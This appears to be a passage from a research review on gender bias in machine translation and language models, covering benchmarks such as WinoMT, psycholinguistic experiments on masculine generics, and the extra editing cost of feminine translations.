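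In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested how accurately Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN conveyed gender when translating into up to eight languages. Accuracy was often little better than guessing. In every language, every system did better on sentences with stereotypical gender roles. They also did better on men than on women, except for Microsoft Translator in German, where there was no gap.

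Some of the low scores are partly due to the scoring method. A system that made everyone a man would be right in 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences, or 47 per cent, but Google Translate scored only 39.6 per cent in Italian, which bias towards men alone can't explain. The scoring program counts a translation as wrong when it finds no gender in it, as with *l'assistente*.

ΔS can also mislead. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, warn that low accuracy can skew it considerably. In the extreme case, a system that translates everyone as a man does equally well on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so its ΔS is zero even though it gets every woman wrong. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations came fairly close, with a ΔS of 5.3 points and a ΔG of 49.4.

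WinoMT also tests a separate skill, working out who a pronoun refers to. Stanovsky and colleagues put a second gender cue right next to the noun by adding "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's. Google Translate's accuracy rose by about 10 points in Spanish, 11 in Russian and 4.5 in Ukrainian. So the system had probably failed to connect the pronoun with the right person in some of the original sentences, though "pretty" is itself a stereotype.

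### One sentence, three measures

A system can get the librarian right without using the pronoun, simply because most librarians are women. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore introduced minimal pair accuracy. They paired sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and counted a pair as correct only if the system got both translations right. In 2026, Manna and colleagues added prior bias, which uses a third version with "they". It is the masculine share of the translations in which the scoring program finds a gender:

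prior bias = masculine / (masculine + feminine)

The table shows how three imaginary systems would do on the librarian sentence.

| System | "she knows" | "he knows" | "they know" | Accuracy | Pair correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the pronoun | *la bibliotecaria* | *il bibliotecario* | *il bibliotecario* | 2 of 2 | yes |
| Always masculine | *il bibliotecario* | *il bibliotecario* | *il bibliotecario* | 1 of 2 | no |
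| Follows the stereotype | *la bibliotecaria* | *la bibliotecaria* | *la bibliotecaria* | 1 of 2 | no |

The second and third systems get the same results on accuracy and the pair test, and differ only on the version with "they". The first system has a perfect score on the pair but still defaults to the masculine when the pronoun doesn't indicate gender, so a system can use cues well and still have a default.

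In 2025, Manna and colleagues tested three older models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, on translation from English into Italian. Overall, the models got 6.1, 30.2 and 38.5 per cent of pairs right, respectively. All three got the librarian pair right, but none ever translated a female mechanic as *la meccanica*, perhaps partly because the word also means the science of mechanics.

### What instruction tuning changed

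The 2026 study applied all the measures to Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct, three 7-billion-parameter models from successive stages of training.

| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy for women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Minimal pair accuracy | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Prior bias (masculine share) | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

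Tossing a coin for each sentence would get 25 per cent of the pairs right. Llama 2 and TowerBase did worse than that because they usually gave a person the same gender whichever pronoun the sentence had. More pretraining, including on translated text, barely changed this tendency.

Instruction tuning narrowed the gap between women and men. Accuracy for women rose from 23.3 per cent in Llama 2 to 52.0 in TowerInstruct, while accuracy for men fell from 80.8 to 72.9. TowerBase is the fairer starting point, since TowerInstruct was built directly on it, and from there accuracy rose 29.4 points for women and fell 5.5 for men. TowerInstruct also got better at using the pronoun, so Manna and colleagues understate the change when they call it a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement. If the model had merely written feminine forms more often, regardless of the pronoun, it would have lost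 about as much accuracy on men as it gained on women, and it could not have tripled its score on the pairs.

The gain was largest for jobs that people associate with men, where the earlier models were weakest. Going by the published percentages, Llama 2 got about 7 per cent of pairs right for these jobs and 19 per cent for jobs associated with women, while TowerInstruct got about 36 and 37 per cent. TowerInstruct still made three in four people masculine when the sentence had "they", and it did slightly worse on the pairs than the older mBART. Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the instruction tuning produced the gain.

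A later check of the scoring suggests that the improvement was, if anything, larger. Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation*, had a linguist label 500 Italian translations from Llama 2 and 500 from TowerInstruct. WinoMT's program agreed with the linguist on 92 per cent of Llama 2's translations and 88 per cent of TowerInstruct's. It failed to detect the gender in about 17 of Llama 2's translations and 35 of TowerInstruct's. WinoMT counts these misses as translation errors, so it penalises TowerInstruct more. A language model used as the judge, Qwen3-8B, was about as accurate, but it tended to assign a gender to words like *l'assistente* that have none, once on the grounds that nouns ending in *-e* are typically feminine.

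### Where the model looks

Manna and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that they use the pronoun. When a language model produces a word, components called attention heads draw information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head gives "she" a weight of 0.19 while the model writes *la bibliotecaria*, 19 per cent of what that head passes on comes from "she".

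Feminine pronouns drew more attention than masculine ones. Manna and colleagues suggest that a model has to override its masculine default to write a feminine form, and so needs more from the pronoun. In the two heads that responded most strongly, the weight on feminine pronouns went up with training:

| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Head 25 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

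The heads were selective, and their weight on the pronoun never exceeded 0.04 when the models translated the word for the other person in the sentence, such as the analyst.

These results are correlational and don't show that greater attention to the cue improves the translations. In the table, attention rose most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, with little change in the translations. The translations improved with TowerInstruct, although attention hardly changed. Manna and colleagues interpret this as a model learning to find the cue first and to act on it only after instruction tuning. That may be right, but an attention weight measures only how much a head takes from a word, not whether the rest of the model uses it.

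The choice of sentences also limits the findings. The researchers analysed only pairs that the models had translated correctly, so nobody knows whether attention was lower in the incorrect translations. In the 2025 study, most of the correct pairs involved jobs associated with women, so "she" usually fitted the stereotype and "he" usually went against it. The difference in attention could therefore come from the stereotype instead of from gender.

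To test for a cause, researchers would have to intervene. One method Manna and colleagues recommend is activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from the "he" sentence into the "she" sentence. If *la bibliotecaria* then changed to *il bibliotecario*, the copied part would have influenced the choice of gender.

### Unscripted sentences

WinoMT's sentences are artificial, and real speech gives different results. *ConGA* used English sentences from TED talks. A linguist labelled every mention of a person in these sentences as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and the study compared the labels with Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART.

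When the English was ambiguous and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, while mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. These masculine shares, 86 and 88 per cent, are higher than TowerInstruct's prior bias on WinoMT. They are somewhat higher than they would be if measured as in WinoMT, because the labels also count masculine plurals for mixed or unknown groups.

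The models handled explicit cues much better here. Where the English showed that a person was a woman and the Italian marked a gender, TowerInstruct chose the right gender 104 times and the wrong one 8 times, while mBART was right 88 times and wrong 25 times. For men, the two models made two mistakes in total. TowerInstruct scored 93 per cent here and 52 per cent on WinoMT partly because *ConGA* sets aside translations with no visible gender. Speakers also probably give more and clearer cues than a single pronoun at the end of a sentence.

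A model can give the same person different genders within one sentence. In one talk, somebody says "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice." TowerInstruct's Italian translation described the listener as *asciutta* ("dry", feminine) in the first half and *bravo* ("good", masculine) in the second.

### Newer systems

Tests published in 2026 found that some large models now use cues well but still have a strong default. In *A Chinese Challenge Set to Assess Gender Bias in Automated Translation*, Xu, Mendes and Hsu (2026) used Google Translate, DeepL and six language models to translate Chinese sentences about 45 occupations into Portuguese. Written Chinese distinguishes "he" (他) from "she" (她), but its nouns have no gender.

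Every system gave the correct gender every time when the word for "male" or "female" stood directly before the occupation. They made more mistakes when a pronoun indicated the gender, especially in complex sentences that named the occupation first. In those sentences, DeepL gave the correct gender for 89 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, and Google Translate had a gap of 49 points. The GPT, Claude and Qwen models did about equally well for men and women, but Llama 3.3, also a language model, had a gap of 69 points in complex sentences that put the pronoun first.

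Each of the 45 occupations appeared in one sentence without a gender cue. All eight systems used the masculine in most of these sentences, from 35 (77.8 per cent) to 42 (93.3 per cent). Women hold more than 60 per cent of US jobs in 15 of these occupations, yet no system produced more than ten translations that weren't masculine. In TowerInstruct, better use of cues had come with a weaker masculine default, but GPT, Claude and Qwen kept the default even though they handled masculine and feminine cues almost equally well.

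Albayrak's *WinoTR* (2026), a Turkish version of WinoMT, shows the same split between default and stereotype. DeepL, Google Translate and an OpenAI system translated it into German and Spanish. Without a gender cue, 62.9 per cent of the translations matched the stereotype for the job. Half of the jobs are stereotypically male, so a system that always used the masculine would score 50 per cent, and one that always followed the stereotype would score 100. The result is much closer to the masculine default. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested five translation models and a general-purpose language model on German and also found that gender bias persists.

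### Checking against the Basque workforce

Murillo and colleagues also compared translations with the real workforce, using their 1,827 Basque sentences, which were adapted from WinoMT and cover 78 occupations. They tested whether occupations with more women in the local workforce were translated as feminine more often. For translations into Spanish, the correlation was highest for GPT-5, at 0.487, compared with 0.390 for Google Translate and 0.191 for Claude Sonnet 4. Extra training on Basque text seems to raise the correlation, which was 0.215 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.409 for a version adapted to Basque.

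A correlation shows only whether a system gets the order of the occupations roughly right. It could do that and still make nearly everyone a man. To measure the overall level, Murillo and colleagues used a score called GRAPE:

GRAPE-M = (masculine share in translation / men's share of the job) − 1

A score of 0 means that the two shares are equal, and 1 means that the masculine share is twice the share of men in the job. Housekeepers had the highest score in Spanish, 23.4. Men are 3.5 per cent of housekeepers, so the systems used the masculine for 24.4 times that share, or about 85 per cent. But the score can only get this high for jobs with very few men. Tailors scored only about half that, 12.4, although by the same calculation the systems used the masculine for about 98 per cent of them. The ranking therefore reflects how few men do a job more than how strongly the systems favour the masculine.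 Nurses were the only occupation that several systems consistently made mostly feminine.

Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, to see whether systems translate texts about women less well. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from news and other real texts, wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each, and had the systems translate both into Basque. They then used two automatic measures to compare the results with human translations.

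The differences were mostly tiny. Of 60 comparisons, five were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Three of the five favoured masculine sentences, all from Spanish, and two favoured feminine ones, both from English. So there is little evidence that these systems translate texts about women less well in general.

The clearest exception was the masculine generic. For three of the fifteen systems, the masculine version had a significantly larger advantage in Spanish sentences such as one about the reputation of *los parisinos* ("Parisians") than in other sentences. The feminine *las parisinas* is rarer in Spanish text and also changes the meaning, because it leaves out the men.

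## How readers interpret masculine generics

Most arguments that forms like *los parisinos* do harm depend on how readers interpret them. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, and their experiments in French and German fairly consistently find that readers think more readily of men than of women. The size of the effect and how much of it comes from the masculine form itself are less clear.

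### Men and women in the next sentence

Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008), in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, gave people pairs of sentences like those Bartl and colleagues used with language models, and asked whether the second was a sensible continuation of the first. In a typical French item, *les voisins* ("the neighbours", masculine) are walking through a station, and in the next sentence several of the women, or in another version several of the men, have no coat because the forecast is sunny. Both continuations make sense if *voisins* covers a mixed group.

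The groups included some that people associate with men (spies), some with women (beauticians) and some in between. English speakers followed these stereotypes. French and German speakers accepted the men more often than the women for every kind of group, even beauticians. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that they also took longer to accept the women. In a 2012 follow-up, reminding participants that the masculine can be generic reduced the bias but did not remove it.

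Measurements of brain activity show a similar pattern. Misersky and colleagues had twenty people read German sentences that introduced a group with a masculine noun, such as *Studenten* ("students"), or a feminine one, and then mentioned men or women. Mentioning women after a masculine noun produced a P600, a rise in voltage about 600 milliseconds after a word, which often shows that the reader is having trouble fitting the word in. Mentioning men after a feminine noun, which is a real contradiction, also produced a P600, but it followed an earlier response that was absent when women were mentioned after a masculine noun. The researchers conclude that readers at first overlook the mismatch between a masculine noun and women, and then have difficulty with it.

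In *Early ERP indices of gender-biased processing elicited by generic masculine role nouns*, Glim, Körner and colleagues (2023) compared the generic masculine with German pairs that name both genders, such as *Studentinnen und Studenten*. The masculine biased early processing towards men, while the pairs biased it towards women.

A shared weakness of these designs is that a reader might stumble over the grammar without having pictured any men. A masculine noun followed by *femmes* or *Frauen* is a mismatch of grammatical gender as well as a possible surprise about who was there. Researchers also can't use brain responses to calculate the number of women that readers overlook.

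### Naming famous people

Asking for names avoids the mismatch. In 2001, Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked 90 German speakers to name three athletes, three singers, three politicians and three television presenters, supposedly to test their knowledge of the media. Some people read the masculine form (*Politiker*), some read both the feminine and masculine forms (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*) and some read the form with a capital I (*PolitikerInnen*). The researchers then counted how many women each person named.

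They found more women with the two inclusive forms than with the masculine. The effect size was d = 0.59, where

d = (average with inclusive forms − average with the masculine) / standard deviation.

With so few people, the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.04. Nearly all of the effect came from the capital I. People named an average of 2.4 women after the masculine, 2.7 after the pair and 4.7 after the capital I.

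Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated the experiment with twelve samples from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They fixed their analysis before collecting the data and worked with two of the original researchers. The direct comparison included 1,479 people and gave d = 0.84, with the effect in the same direction in every sample. This time the pair also raised the average number of women, from 2.5 out of twelve after the masculine to 3.6 (d = 0.51). The capital I raised it to 5.5 (d = 1.37).

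The full experiment had 2,697 participants. It added two categories, actors and writers, and two wordings, the gender star and a neutral wording that avoided gendered nouns, along the lines of "three persons in the domain of politics". The table shows the sum of the averages for the six categories, so the highest possible score is 18.

| Wording of the request | Women named by men | Women named by women |
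|---|---|---|
| Masculine (*Politiker*) | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Neutral | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Pair (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*) | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Gender star (*Politiker\*innen*) | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Capital I (*PolitikerInnen*) | 6.9 | 9.3 |

Compared with the neutral wording, the masculine lowered the number of women named by about 16 per cent, while the pair raised it by about 19 per cent and the capital I by about 70 per cent. Even with the neutral wording, people named mostly men. This partly reflects who is famous, since participants thought men were more visible in five of the six fields. But they thought male and female singers were about equally visible, and with the neutral wording women still made up 41 per cent of the singers named by women and 26 per cent of those named by men.

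About 12 per cent of people who read the masculine form named no women, and most people who named only men said they had understood the request as asking for men. When Brohmer and colleagues excluded everyone who had read a form as meaning only men or only women, they could no longer detect a difference between the masculine and the neutral wording. This suggests that the masculine has a large effect on a few readers and little or none on the rest. The effect is still real, because taking a generic masculine to mean men is the misreading that critics of the form worry about.

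The capital I caused the opposite misreading. *PolitikerInnen* differs from the feminine *Politikerinnen* by one capital letter, and 8 per cent of the people who read it named only women. When the capital I was used for singers, women made up 77 per cent of the names given by female participants and 61 per cent of those given by male participants, though participants believed that only half of singers were women. With the gender star, the figures were 63 and 50 per cent.

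Participants' politics and their opinions of gender-fair language made no detectable difference to the effect of the wording, but the study was too small to rule out modest differences.

### Guessing how many women were there

Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp (2023), in *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?*, had French speakers read a short text about a professional gathering, such as a regional gathering of musicians in Amiens. Some read the masculine *musiciens*, and others read the pair *musiciens et musiciennes* or the shortened form *musicien.ne.s*. Participants then used a slider to estimate the percentages of men and women at the gathering. Each person saw only one text, so that nobody could work out the experiment's purpose by comparing forms.

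The first experiment had 153 participants and used six professions that people think are about half women. The pair and the shortened form both raised the estimated share of women by about 10 points compared with the masculine. The second experiment had 305 participants and used professions that people associate with men, such as electricians, or with women, such as cashiers. The pair raised the estimate by about 7 points and the shortened form by about 9.

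Xiao and colleagues also compared the estimates with an earlier survey in which people had judged the share of women in each profession. The table gives the difference in percentage points. A positive number means that readers estimated a higher share of women at the gathering than survey respondents had estimated for the profession.

| Profession | Masculine | Pair | Shortened form |
|---|---|---|---|
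| About half women | −10.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Associated with men | +7.5 | +19.3 | +19.2 |
| Associated with women | −20.2 | −17.9 | −12.4 |

The inclusive forms almost exactly corrected the male bias for evenly split professions. But for professions associated with men, they overshot by 19 points, and the masculine form came closest to the survey results. This is the clearest evidence that gender-fair forms can make readers imagine more women than they believe there are.

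The overshoot probably has less to do with women than it appears to, because every form, including the masculine, moved the estimates towards half, up for electricians and down for cashiers. A reader who knows nothing about a particular gathering has good reason to hedge this way. If readers hedge about equally for both kinds of profession, averaging the two rows cancels out the hedging, as in Rowe and colleagues' estimate of a model's default. The remaining bias is 6.4 points towards men for the masculine, 0.7 points towards women for the pair and 3.4 points towards women for the shortened form.

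The pair also pulled estimates towards half more strongly than the masculine did, perhaps because naming both genders suggests a mixed group. Storme (2026), in *Experimental investigations around gender-fair language*, reports a similar result for French job advertisements. The 180 participants estimated the share of women among the people an advertisement was aimed at. For a job they would otherwise have thought evenly split, both pairs and neutral wording led to higher estimates than the masculine. But estimates followed the job's stereotype more closely with neutral wording than with pairs.

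The comparison shows only that neutral wording does less than paired forms to counter readers' existing stereotypes. Universiteit Leiden's *What makes a text ‘gender fair’?* (2025) overstates this result in a headline saying that concealing gender "actually promotes stereotyping".

The alternative that comes closest to balance depends on the task. In a French experiment with timed judgements about pairs of sentences, full pairs were balanced, shortened forms slightly favoured women, and neutral nouns left a small male bias. *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* (Körner, Glim and Rummer, 2024) notes that some German alternatives to the masculine produce a bias towards women.

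### Nouns with only one gender

The masculine *musiciens* has a feminine counterpart, so a reader might reason that a writer who had women in mind would have mentioned *musiciennes*. To test whether masculine gender affects interpretation when there is no feminine alternative, Storme and Delaloye Saillen used French nouns whose gender stays the same whether they refer to a man or a woman, such as the feminine *une vedette* ("a star") and the masculine *un talent* ("a talent").

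Sixty people read sentences in which a *vedette* (a feminine noun) or a *talent* (a masculine noun) of song was invited to chair a jury, and rated the person from 1 (certainly a man) to 7 (certainly a woman). Across 14 such pairs, ratings leaned male for the masculine nouns but did not lean female for the feminine ones. Competition therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the pairs are not perfectly matched, and some of the nouns may have stereotypes of their own.

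A later experiment added words that agree with the noun, such as *arrivé* or *arrivée* ("arrived"). It used 18 pairs of nouns, with 108 people reading the sentences and another 108 listening to them. Among readers, agreement that shows only in spelling widened the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by about half, and agreement that can also be heard widened it by about a third. Among listeners, the gap widened by about a fifth. A French text that keeps adding masculine adjectives and participles might therefore produce a stronger male bias than a single noun, but Storme and colleagues tested only one added word.

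Floris, Cella and Borgna (2026), in *Who's the Surgeon?*, tested the masculine generic with a well-known riddle. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The most likely explanation is that the surgeon is his mother.

An experiment with 691 Italian secondary-school pupils used a riddle in which the father dies and the surgeon is the mother. When the riddle used the masculine *chirurgo*, 18.6 per cent of pupils found the answer. The figure was 37.6 per cent with the neutral phrase *persona che opera* ("person who operates") and 52.5 per cent with the starred form *chirurg\**. In a version where the mother dies and the surgeon is the father, 91.4 per cent found the answer.

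The wording clearly mattered, but neither alternative isolates the effect of removing the masculine. *Persona* is grammatically feminine, and Storme's results suggest that this alone could make a woman come to mind more easily. *Persona* also replaces the word "surgeon", which people associate with men. Pupils may have taken the star as a hint that gender was the key to the riddle.

### English, where the noun has no gender

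English speakers find the riddle hard too, although "surgeon" has no grammatical gender. Floris and colleagues cite a survey of 3,010 people, representative of the US population, in which only 18 per cent thought of the mother, about the same share as among the Italian pupils who read *chirurgo*. The two groups differ too much for a precise comparison, but people clearly don't need a masculine noun to assume that a surgeon is a man.

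Gastil found in 1990 that generic *he* brought men to mind more than *he/she* or singular *they* did. People also assume that someone is a man when the text contains no gendered word. In one experiment, Americans completed short passages such as "Smith woke up early to walk the dog. After making coffee …" The 152 people who saw only surnames used *he* in 82 per cent of their answers and *she* in 8 per cent. Other groups saw first names or full names, chosen to range from masculine to feminine, and used the two pronouns about equally.

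This may be only partly a default. English speakers use bare surnames for men more often than for women, especially at work, so a bare surname is weak evidence that the person is a man. An 82 per cent share still seems high for such weak evidence, and the bias also appears without names. One group estimated that 49 per cent of bakers are women, but when another group continued stories about a baker, they used *she* only about 30 per cent of the time.

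During the 2016 US presidential campaign, people gave Hillary Clinton a 50 to 60 per cent chance of winning, yet used *she* in only about 10 per cent of their sentences about the next president. About half of the sentences used *they*. People's choice of pronoun can therefore be more biased towards men than their beliefs are, so a language model trained on their writing would learn a stronger masculine default than we would expect from a survey of their opinions.

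### Readability and motivation

*A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German* collected 38 studies and found that, overall, gender-fair forms did not significantly impair comprehension, reading time or motivation, although critics often say they make texts harder to read. They also did not significantly worsen judgements of a text's style or quality. They made readers more likely to think of women and non-binary people, and improved how people saw professions, job advertisements and candidates. They also had some motivational benefits, particularly for women and girls.

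These null results are reassuring, but they do not prove that there is no impairment, especially since many of the studies are small. The review recommends more diverse samples. *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?* (2025), another review, reaches the same general conclusion but mentions research that found worse comprehension under particular conditions or only a partial reduction in male bias. A page of paired forms also burdens readers more than a single one does, so the average result may not hold for every text.

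### What the linguists object to

A German article on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes translated journalism, collects objections to this research. The linguist Gisela Zifonun argues that the tests don't show whether people generally connect the generic masculine with sex, and that some use words with an obviously masculine interpretation. Ewa Trutkowski objects that no study examines the different associations a word can have in different sentences. Franz Rainer considers the bias usually small and says that with context there is "almost no bias".

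Zifonun's complaint about the choice of words doesn't apply to the best experiments. Xiao and colleagues found a male bias for professions that people think are evenly split, and Gygax and colleagues found one even for beauticians. Zifonun's article also says that speakers of genderless languages such as Turkish think of pilots as men. That is good evidence for stereotypes, but they can't explain why two randomly chosen groups give different answers about the same profession when only the form of the noun differs.

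In one French experiment, 1,018 people estimated the share of women for 22 role nouns shown in isolation, and the masculine again produced the lowest estimates. The bias also appeared in context, both in Xiao and colleagues' short text and in Storme's sentences. More masculine agreement strengthened the bias in Storme's results, which suggests that adding context does not always weaken it. Context that gives information about the people, for example that half of them are women, would presumably weaken it.

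Trutkowski's objection is harder to answer. Xiao and colleagues used essentially one passage for all their professions, and Brohmer and colleagues used one kind of request. Storme varied the sentences more, but mainly to test agreement. None of these experiments tests the same noun in news reports, instructions and conversation, so they don't show how strong the bias is in ordinary reading. Trutkowski's example is a sentence stating that 60.5 million citizens can vote in a German election. A reader might take in the number without imagining anyone, and a task that asks for names or percentages can't rule that out.

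*The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) reports a field experiment on a major German job platform. Changing job titles from the generic masculine to a gender-fair form raised women's applications in business and management by about 50 per cent, with no fall in men's. This answers the objection that the effects occur only in artificial settings, but it isn't direct evidence about whom readers imagine. The researchers interpret the title as a signal about the employer's culture, so women may have applied because the employer seemed welcoming, even if they hadn't taken the masculine title to mean a man.

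The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The article gives the 2001 averages of 2.4 women after the masculine and 2.7 after the pair as an example of a modest effect. In the much larger replication, that gap grew from 0.3 to 1.1, with nearly 50 per cent more women after the pair than after the masculine. The inclusive forms together had a d of 0.84, which is large by the usual standards in psychology. Rainer has a better case when the comparison is with neutral wording, where the masculine lowered the number of women by only 16 per cent. Writers who replace a masculine noun with a neutral one should therefore expect a small change, smaller than if they named women explicitly.

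The article also cites a 2012 study in which German speakers understood 97 per cent of masculine plurals as gender-neutral. This is compatible with the other results, because readers can know that a word includes women and still think of men first. In the replication, 88 per cent of the people who read the masculine form named at least one woman, so they evidently didn't think the request excluded women, but as a group they named fewer women than people who read any other form.

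Critics have fairly complained that much of the older research used small samples made up mostly of students. That complaint doesn't apply to the replication, which included two panels of adults with average ages of 48 and 54.

### Text written by a language model

None of the papers described here reports using text written by a language model. Their results probably apply in part to such text, because *étudiants* is the same word whether a person or a model wrote it. But a chatbot's answer differs from the texts used in the experiments in ways that could change the size of the effect.

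Masculine generics in chatbot answers are mostly passing mentions, and nobody asks the reader to picture the people. A 2018 experiment by Kollmayer and colleagues suggests that such mentions can still influence whom readers think of. They gave 517 German speakers a text to read before the surgeon riddle. Of those who read masculine generics, 33 per cent then thought of the mother, compared with 44 per cent of those who read gender-fair language. The gender-fair text may also have drawn attention to gender as a topic, so the masculine may not explain the whole difference.

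The effect could be stronger in longer texts. A long French answer may contain dozens of masculine nouns, adjectives and participles, compared with one or two in Storme's sentences, and nobody knows whether the bias keeps growing or soon levels off. The effect could also be weaker if readers know that a machine wrote the text. They may take a gender star, or its absence, as a sign of what a human writer thinks about women, but draw no such conclusion about a chatbot.

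Researchers could test both possibilities with real chatbot answers. Some readers would get an answer as the model wrote it, and others would get a version with masculine-feminine pairs or neutral nouns. The researchers would tell half of each group that a person had written the answer. A later task that doesn't mention gender, such as naming people in the profession, would show whether the wording had any effect.

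## Effects on users: editing work, job texts, chat and images

A woman who puts her biography through Google Translate may get an Italian text about a man. She, or a translator she hires, then has to change the articles, nouns, adjectives and participles. Researchers can easily time this work, whereas it is hard to observe whom a reader has in mind. Savoldi and colleagues measured it in 2024, in what they believe is the first study of its kind. For most other uses of generated text and images, researchers have measured only the output and inferred its effect on people.

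### Correcting translations into both genders

The 88 participants were 74 professional translators and 14 Italian secondary-school students with good English. Each received about 30 English sentences with Google's translation into Italian, Spanish or German, and was told which gender the people in them should have. They made half of their translations feminine and half masculine, fixing only essential errors. Different people produced the two versions of a sentence, so nobody worked faster from having seen it before. No participant knew the purpose of the study.

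Most of the sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and didn't reveal the person's gender, such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". Others were biographical sentences with "she" or "he", or first-person remarks from TED talks, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself". Savoldi and colleagues recorded how long the editing took and how much the editors changed:

edit rate = 100 × edits / words in the corrected translation

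An edit inserts, deletes, replaces or moves words. Changing the masculine *Il dottore è arrivato* ("The doctor has arrived") to the feminine *La dottoressa è arrivata* replaces three of four words, so the edit rate is 75. The table gives the results for 250 sentences in each setting, with times in hours and minutes.

| Translation | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edit rate, feminine | Edit rate, masculine |
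|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 |
| Italian, first person | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| Italian, gender unstated | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 |
| Spanish, gender unstated | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 |
| German, gender unstated | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 |
| Italian, gender unstated (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 |

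On average, the feminine version took about 35 seconds per sentence to edit, just over twice the 16 seconds for the masculine version. Its edit rate was 3.2 times as high according to the paper's averages, although the paper's text gives the figure as four times. The gap was smallest where the English stated the person's gender, but the feminine version still took 36 per cent longer.

The difference came from how many sentences needed changing. Editors changed an average of 221 of the 250 sentences to make the feminine version and only 64 to make the masculine one. But each changed sentence took longer in the masculine version (about 64 seconds, compared with 40), and this was true in all six settings. The few corrections to the masculine versions presumably dealt with other, harder mistakes.

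The measured gap is probably somewhat too large. Savoldi and colleagues counted an unchanged sentence as taking no time, although the editor still has to read it, and the masculine versions had far more unchanged sentences. If reading each one took ten seconds, the feminine version would take about 2:32 on average and the masculine about 1:39, a ratio of about one and a half to one.

Students and professionals working on the same sentences both spent about an hour and 40 minutes more on the feminine version than on the masculine one. Savoldi and colleagues report a wider gap among the students in percentage terms, with the feminine version taking students 330 per cent longer and professionals 178 per cent longer. The students' percentage is higher because they corrected almost nothing except gender and so finished the masculine version in half the time the professionals took.

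### Who pays for the extra edits

To put a price on the difference, Savoldi and colleagues averaged the figures for the three sets of Italian sentences that professionals had edited. The average set had 5,629 English words, with an edit rate of 10.92 for the feminine version and 4.60 for the masculine. The researchers assumed that a full translation costs €0.09 per word. Agencies pay translators a fraction of this to correct machine translations.

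Under one common scheme, the fraction depends on the edit rate. It is 35 per cent for rates below 10 and 40 per cent for rates between 10 and 20. To within a cent, the two versions therefore cost:

feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.40 = €202.63

masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.35 = €177.30

The customer pays €25.33 (14 per cent) more for the feminine version. Under the other scheme, the agency fixes a price per word in advance. At 35 per cent of the full rate, both versions cost €177.30, and the translator does the extra work without extra pay.

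Savoldi and colleagues write that the first scheme compensates translators for the extra effort, but it does so only partly. For these three sets, the feminine versions took 78 per cent longer and paid 14 per cent more. Under either scheme, then, translators are not fully paid for the extra work.

The €25 also depends on where the price bands fall, because 10.92 is only just above the threshold of 10. If the agency priced the three sets separately, only the biographies with unstated gender would cost more in the feminine. The first-person sentences needed two and a half times as much editing in the feminine, but both edit rates were below 10, so the price would be the same. The calculation shows how the default can cost somebody money, but it isn't an estimate of what women typically pay.

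Most people who use Google Translate don't hire anyone to correct the translation. If they notice a wrong gender, they spend their own time fixing it. Someone who doesn't know the target language well may miss the error and send the text as it is.

### Whether automatic scores predict the work

Most studies of gender in translation score the output automatically and don't involve users. One common score, BLEU, measures how closely a translation matches the words and phrases of a reference translation. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the difference between its feminine and masculine BLEU scores with the difference in editing. The correlation was −0.19 for the edit rate and −0.18 for time. A negative correlation is expected, because better translations have higher BLEU scores and need fewer edits, but these correlations are weak, with one measure accounting for less than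 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Two other automatic scores did no better.

The gap also looked small in the scores. The largest relative difference between feminine and masculine on any score was 27 per cent, whereas the edit rate was 58 to 636 per cent higher for feminine than for masculine.

Savoldi and colleagues conclude that automatic scores don't reliably reflect the effect on users, but their averages suggest a less negative conclusion for whole sets of text. For the five sets that professionals edited, BLEU ranks the relative gaps in the same order as the edit rate, from Italian with stated gender (the smallest) to German (the largest). Five sets are very few, but BLEU may still show a developer which language has the worse problem, even though it can't predict the editing work for a particular sentence.

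### Would a language model cause the same work?

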